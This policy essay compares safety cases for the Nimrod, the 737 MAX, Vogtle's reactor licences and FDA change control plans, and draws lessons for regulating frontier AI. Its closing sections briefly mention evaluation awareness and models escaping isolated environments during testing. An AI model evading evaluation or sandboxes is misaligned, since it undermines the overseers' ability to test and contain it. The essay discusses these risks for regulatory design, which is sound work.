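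The same engineers might well have reached the same answer, though. Boeing had considered whether the low-speed change required a new analysis and decided it did not. If engineers doing a late analysis had still assumed a four-second response and a correction after every activation, they could have approved Revision E as easily as Revision C. Much of the contrary evidence was available before the redesign, so waiting would not have been enough to make Boeing use it. By the time of a late analysis, adding a second sensor or simulator training would also have disrupted the schedule.

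The FAA's response to the first crash supports this doubt. In November 2018 it ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with unwanted stabilizer movement. It was still assuming that pilots would stop the fault, despite the directly relevant evidence that one crew had just failed to do so. The aircraft kept flying until after the second crash.

A rule for reopening the safety analysis would probably have helped more than doing the analysis later. For example, Boeing could have decided in advance that any increase in the software's authority would require a new assessment by people outside the design team. Dynamic safety cases would apply the same idea to AI models. If a developer uses drills to time its staff's response to an alert, the drills should be unannounced, since a real alert may surprise the staff as much as the pilots were surprised.

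### Timing, independence and pressure

Timing was only a small part of the inquiries' criticism. The Nimrod inquiry proposed four principles for military flying: leadership, independence, people and simplicity. It made recommendations in eight areas, only one of which was safety cases. The Joint Authorities Technical Review made 12 main recommendations, one of which was mainly about changes during certification. In that one, the review asked for earlier FAA involvement and for ways to feed design changes back into the safety analysis. Most of the others covered topics such as outdated rules, human factors, training and the FAA's staffing.

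The inquiries discuss independence and competence much more. The Nimrod's independent adviser failed to read the reports. On the 737 MAX, each team assessed the safety of its own design. The panel could not tell whether Boeing had a separate safety group to coordinate the work, and recommended one with the authority to change designs. The gap between Revision C and Revision E was simple enough that an outside reader with all the documents would probably have noticed it.

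Pressure affected both projects. From 2000, the part of the MOD that supported the Nimrod had to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and Haddon-Cave concluded that safety suffered as managers focused on financial targets. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model, and the managers of the 737 MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, 39% of respondents said they felt undue pressure. An AI company could face similar pressure whether it writes its safety case before training or after evaluating the trained model, since it may be in a hurry both to start training and to release the model.

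The accidents don't show how often early or late safety cases fail, because investigators study aircraft that crash and rarely examine mediocre safety cases for other aircraft in as much detail. Investigators also know which hazard mattered, whereas the engineers had to pick it out from many others. But even without hindsight, the people responsible for the Nimrod could have read the reports they approved, and Boeing could have analysed the software it was about to put into service.

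## Reactor licences and medical software approved in advance

Nobody redid the safety analysis when Boeing made its MCAS software more powerful. US regulators of nuclear reactors and medical software have formal procedures for such late changes. In both fields, a company can get early approval by agreeing to tests its product must pass later, and it must follow a set procedure to change the product or the tests. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took this approach with two new reactors at Vogtle, a power station in Georgia, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses it for medical software that manufacturers expect to retrain.

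### Two ways to license a reactor

On the older route, called Part 50, a company needs two approvals. It submits a preliminary safety analysis report to get a construction permit, usually before the design is finished. It completes the design during construction, then submits a final safety analysis report to get an operating licence. The two reports resemble the preliminary and operational safety cases that Kelly describes. The company can use what it learns while building, but it may spend billions of dollars before it finds out whether it will be allowed to run the plant.

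The NRC added another route, Part 52, in 1989 to settle safety and environmental questions earlier, according to its *Early site permits, standard design certifications, and combined licenses*. Under Part 52, a company can apply for a combined licence, which lets it build the plant and then operate it if the plant meets a list of "inspections, tests, analyses, and acceptance criteria". Each entry pairs a check with the result the plant must achieve. Most entries come from the NRC's earlier certification of a standard reactor design, and the rest concern the site, according to the NRC's *Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria (ITAAC)*.

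The criteria in the licence have to be "necessary and sufficient" to give the NRC reasonable assurance that a plant meeting all of them complies with the licence and the law. The company carries out the tests, and the NRC inspects a sample of the work. The plant can't operate until the NRC finds that it meets every criterion, and the public has only a "very narrow opportunity" to request a hearing on whether it does, according to the NRC's *Pre-Operational ITAAC Hearing Process for New Reactors*. If the plant fails a criterion, the federal regulations in the eCFR allow the company to fix the plant or ask to amend the licence. To amend a criterion that comes from the standard design, the company also needs an exemption.

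Under the combined licence, the NRC still makes a decision after construction, but a much narrower one. It has already accepted the design, so it mainly has to decide whether the company built what it promised and whether the plant passed the agreed tests.

### The cost of early criteria at Vogtle

Vogtle Units 3 and 4 were the first reactors to go through the whole Part 52 process. The NRC issued their combined licences in February 2012, and its staff later reviewed the experience in the *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report*, sent out by Nist and Lopez-Santiago (2024).

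Unit 3 started with 875 acceptance criteria and finished with 398. The number fell because the company, Southern Nuclear, had asked to delete duplicates and combine similar criteria to reduce its paperwork, so the drop doesn't mean the NRC relaxed the standard by half. One drawback of combining criteria was that the company couldn't close a large combined criterion until it had finished the last part, often near the end of construction.

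By August 2023, the NRC had processed 195 requests to amend the two licences, about one every three weeks since it issued them. More than half also involved an exemption from the standard design. Some requests had almost nothing to do with safety. For example, the company needed an amendment to edit a document's bibliography because the whole document had protected status.

Several of the criteria were too specific. One required nitrogen for a flow test, but the plant's nitrogen system wasn't ready. Compressed air would have worked just as well, but the company had to request an amendment and an exemption to use it. Another required a coating to have a density of at least 100 pounds per cubic foot. One batch measured 99.88, so the company had to write an analysis defending it, which the NRC then had to review.

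A third criterion was impossible to meet. It required inspecting the protective sheaths on certain temperature-sensor cables after installation. The company could install the sensors only after loading fuel, but it couldn't load fuel until the plant had met every criterion. The NRC approved the company's amendment removing the requirement to inspect the sheaths in place.

The operating rules in the licence caused similar trouble. They were written for the worst case, a reactor that had been running at full power. When leaks and vibrations appeared in Unit 3's pipes, the reactor had fuel but had never started a chain reaction. Following the rules would have meant delays and extra tests without making the unused reactor any safer, so the NRC granted urgent amendments. Southern Nuclear then asked in advance for more suitable startup rules for Unit 4.

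The NRC had to learn how to handle so many changes. Its average review time for an amendment rose from 164 days in 2013 to 250 days in 2016. In 2017 managers set a target of finishing 90% of reviews within 180 days. Timeliness improved, although only 63% of all the Vogtle reviews met that deadline. Staff also created a faster process for simple requests and used it to complete two in 46 and 63 days.

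Southern Nuclear could sometimes keep working while the NRC reviewed a licence amendment. It could ask whether the NRC objected to a construction change, and go ahead if there was no objection. If the NRC later refused the amendment, the company would have to undo the work.

This effort did simplify the end of the project. Southern Nuclear reported on 29 July 2022 that Unit 3 had met its last criterion, and the NRC allowed it to load fuel and begin operation five days later. For Unit 4, permission took eight days. If Southern Nuclear and the NRC had still been arguing about the standard then, a finished reactor would have stood idle.

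The NRC concluded that it had achieved its safety mission without unnecessarily delaying construction, but it was judging its own work, and Southern Nuclear complained about the administrative burden. Vogtle is also only one site, and the company building two reactors of the same design at V.C. Summer in South Carolina abandoned them in 2017.

Precise criteria also helped inspectors find faults. In June 2022, about five weeks before Southern Nuclear declared Unit 3 complete, NRC inspectors found that cables for several valves were less than the required inch apart. They rated the safety significance as very low, but the company couldn't easily argue that the cables were far enough apart. It might have done so if the licence had asked only for "adequate" separation.

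### Agreeing on the test as well as the result

A criterion can be fixed for ten years without the company and the regulator agreeing on what it means. At Vogtle, one criterion covered control of access to the site. Southern Nuclear thought it could satisfy this by inspecting the layout of the barriers, but the NRC wanted proof that the equipment worked. Some other criteria required tests under "pre-operational" conditions, but nobody had defined the pressure, temperature or flow. For one set of valves, a test under full operating conditions would have put the plant through a violent change in pressure.

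Part 52 partly remedies this by requiring the company to tell the NRC, at least 225 days before the scheduled fuel loading, how it plans to satisfy each criterion it hasn't yet met. After a pilot project in 2016, Southern Nuclear submitted many of these plans much earlier. Reviewing them early helped the NRC discover disagreements and saved time later, although the plan for the access controls was too vague to reveal the problem.

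These notices closely resemble an evidence plan in a safety case. An AI developer could set a capability threshold before training, then send a regulator its detailed test methods before anyone runs the tests. The regulator could then object to weak elicitation before the developer had a reassuring score to defend.

### Planned changes to medical software

A manufacturer that makes a significant change to a medical device usually has to ask FDA for permission again, which is a nuisance if the device contains a diagnostic model that the manufacturer wants to keep improving. Under a law passed in 2022, FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without another application.

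FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a plan with three parts. FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025 and kept the same three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make and how the changed device should perform.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the acceptance criteria. The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites.
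- The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol will control the risks.

The manufacturer can't use the plan to give the device a major new purpose, such as turning a program that FDA cleared to help diagnose one lung disease into a cancer detector. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that a plan doesn't permit "unrestricted model replacement".

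Changes that aren't in the plan fall under the ordinary rules, so the manufacturer needs a new application for any significant one. It will probably also need one if it makes a planned change without following the protocol, or if the updated model fails its acceptance criterion. Selling a device that deviates from the plan would generally break the law, and FDA can seize the product or seek an injunction. The manufacturer can ask to amend the plan, but must wait for FDA's approval before using the amended plan. It doesn't have to make any of the planned changes.

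### An updated model for lung scans

Fibresolve is a program that examines CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised the original version in 2024. In November 2025, it cleared a change control plan that lets the maker, Imvaria, alter the model's architecture, add training data, or use other patient information alongside the scan (FDA, 2025). The updated model must be "non-inferior" to the earlier one, so tests must rule out a drop in performance larger than a set margin.

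Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, tested an update that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the program uses the original model. The team, which included Imvaria staff, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity is the share of those 83 that the program identified, and specificity is the share of the other 217 that it cleared.

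| Measure | Original | Update | Level to exceed | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | 30% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | 80% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The protocol allowed a margin of 10 points, so the update would pass if the lower end of each interval was above −10, and it passed easily. The update found only three more of the 83 patients and wrongly flagged three fewer of the others, an improvement small enough to be due to chance.

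A 10-point margin alone would be a loose standard. If the interval for sensitivity had been equally wide, an update that missed four more patients than the original could still have passed. The fixed level is stricter. If Imvaria applies that test to all 300 patients, the program has to find at least 33 of the 83 to show, at the usual 5% significance level, that its sensitivity is above 30%. The original found 34, so an update could miss only one more. A fixed level also stops small declines from adding up over a series of updates, which could happen if each update only had to come close to the last.

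The test is weaker in its reuse of patients. Imvaria already knew how the original model performed on them, and it could test every future update on the same group. As in research without preregistration, a company that tried enough unacceptable updates could have one pass by luck. Nothing suggests that Imvaria did this, but a plan could prevent it by requiring new patients or a record of every attempt.

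It is also unclear whether Imvaria had already built the update when it set the criterion. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe the plan as part of the original authorisation, but FDA's records show that the agency received it in June 2025 and cleared it that November. The cleared plan already mentions age, sex and lung tests as possible inputs. FDA's approval of the plan is some protection, because even if Imvaria had already seen good results, it would still have had to persuade FDA that its margin was reasonable.

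### How many manufacturers use the plans

Dabek and colleagues found predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for 43 of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4% (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The researchers couldn't identify why more manufacturers don't use the plans. One possible reason is that manufacturers must know which changes they will want before they can get them approved.

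Use of predetermined change control plans seems to be growing. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of records up to April 2026, found 34 radiology devices with such plans, 22 of which FDA had cleared in 2025. The exact totals are uncertain because FDA's public database did not match the device's own summary for nine of the 34.

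The review also found that the public summaries left out how manufacturers would monitor performance and what decline would trigger retraining. The FDA may have seen these details in private, but doctors and patients can't check them. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider defines in advance, though *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how much detail the provider must give.

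### How the two systems divide the commitment

Reactor licensing and medical software have little in common technically, but the regulators divide the work in a similar way.

| | Combined reactor licence | Change control plan |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed early | The design and its acceptance criteria | The permitted changes, the tests and their acceptance criteria |
| Evidence produced later | Inspections and tests of the finished plant | Tests of the updated model |
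| Who judges the evidence | The company, then the NRC | The manufacturer, under a protocol FDA has approved |
| If the product fails | The company fixes the plant or seeks an amendment | The manufacturer drops the update or applies to FDA again |

In both systems, the company accepts a criterion before it has the result, and failing to meet the criterion has consequences. A scientist who fails to confirm a preregistered hypothesis can still publish, but Southern Nuclear couldn't have loaded fuel if it had missed a criterion. A company can also correct a bad criterion, as Southern Nuclear did with the sensor cables, but someone outside the company has to agree.

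The main difference is who judges the later evidence. The NRC checks it before the reactor operates, whereas the FDA lets the manufacturer apply the agreed test and release the update. The FDA's method is much faster and makes sense for small changes to a known product. It would be a poor way to approve something whose failure could be catastrophic, because the manufacturer has an incentive to read a borderline result favourably.

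### Where the comparison with frontier models fails

The criteria at Vogtle were for checking that a finished plant matched an approved design. A frontier developer has no comparable design because it doesn't specify its model's abilities in advance, so nobody could honestly call a list of AI evaluations "sufficient" in the NRC's sense.

Experience with one reactor also helps with the next. At Vogtle, direct inspection of the acceptance criteria for Unit 3 took 29% more hours than planned. For Unit 4, which had the same design, it took 32% fewer. But a new frontier model is seldom a copy of the last one, and its dangers often come from the differences.

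A change control plan is an even worse fit for a new frontier model. Fibresolve gives a yes-or-no answer about one disease, and specialists use it alongside other evidence. People use a frontier model for thousands of purposes, including many its developer never considered. Training a new model is also close to the unrestricted replacement that such a plan can't cover.

Non-inferiority would also be a dangerous standard for a more capable model. If an old model and a new one both answer 1% of requests for help with a weapon, the new one is no worse on this measure, but its answers may be far more useful to an attacker. Evaluation awareness is another problem, which reactors and lung-scan software don't have.

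Reactors also have a clear dividing line. A new reactor poses no radiation danger to the public until it has fuel, so the nuclear industry wanted more freedom to make changes before then. AI developers don't have such a clear line. OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environments during evaluation and training, well before release. A rule that lets a developer make a change now and undo it later would suit a change to its test software, but not one that weakened the sandbox.

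### What would carry over

The older two-step route is probably a better model for frontier AI than the combined licence. A developer would get permission to train based on a preliminary case, with the design still open to revision, and would need a second approval to use or release the model. The preliminary case could still set a few fixed criteria for things the developer controls, such as who can access the weights and how quickly staff can stop a run. It could also set the capability thresholds at which stronger safeguards become necessary.

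The experience at Vogtle suggests that those criteria should specify what matters for safety and leave other details open. An evaluation plan that names one prompt or software tool may have the same problem as the nitrogen test, because a better one could appear before testing starts. The plan could instead require methods at least as strong as the best public ones. Terms such as "the finished model" need exact definitions, since a developer might otherwise choose the saved copy with the lowest danger score.

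The amendment process should separate minor corrections from changes in the standard. A developer could replace a broken test script within a day and publish a note about it. Raising a danger threshold should require approval from someone outside the company, and the old threshold should apply until then. Under this rule, Anthropic would have needed outside approval to loosen its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4.

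Change control plans could work for updates to safeguards. Suppose a regulator approves a plan for retraining a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. The developer tests the old and new filters on 1,000 attacks that were not used to develop either one, and the results differ on 20 of them. The 95% interval for the difference in detection rates would then extend about 0.9 points either way. If the plan required the interval to rule out a drop of more than one point, a new filter that caught as many attacks as the old one would just pass.

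The plan would have to require testing each update against new attacks, since attackers adapt. It would also have to name the model the filter protects. If the developer installed a more capable model, each missed attack could do more harm, so that change should fall outside the plan. So should giving the model internet access or publishing its weights, which are the nearest equivalents to a new intended use. The developer could keep the old filter as a fallback, as Fibresolve does with its original model.

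The regulator is the hardest feature to copy. Nist and Lopez-Santiago estimate that by September 2023 the NRC had charged Southern Nuclear for about 320,000 hours of work on the two reactors, or roughly 180 years of full-time work, and it had spent many more hours that it didn't charge to the project. An AI regulator would have to work much faster, because a review as long as the NRC's 250-day average in 2016 could outlast the training run. Some AI laws give officials or auditors access to a developer's documents, but none gives them the NRC's role of approving both the criteria and the evidence before the developer can proceed.
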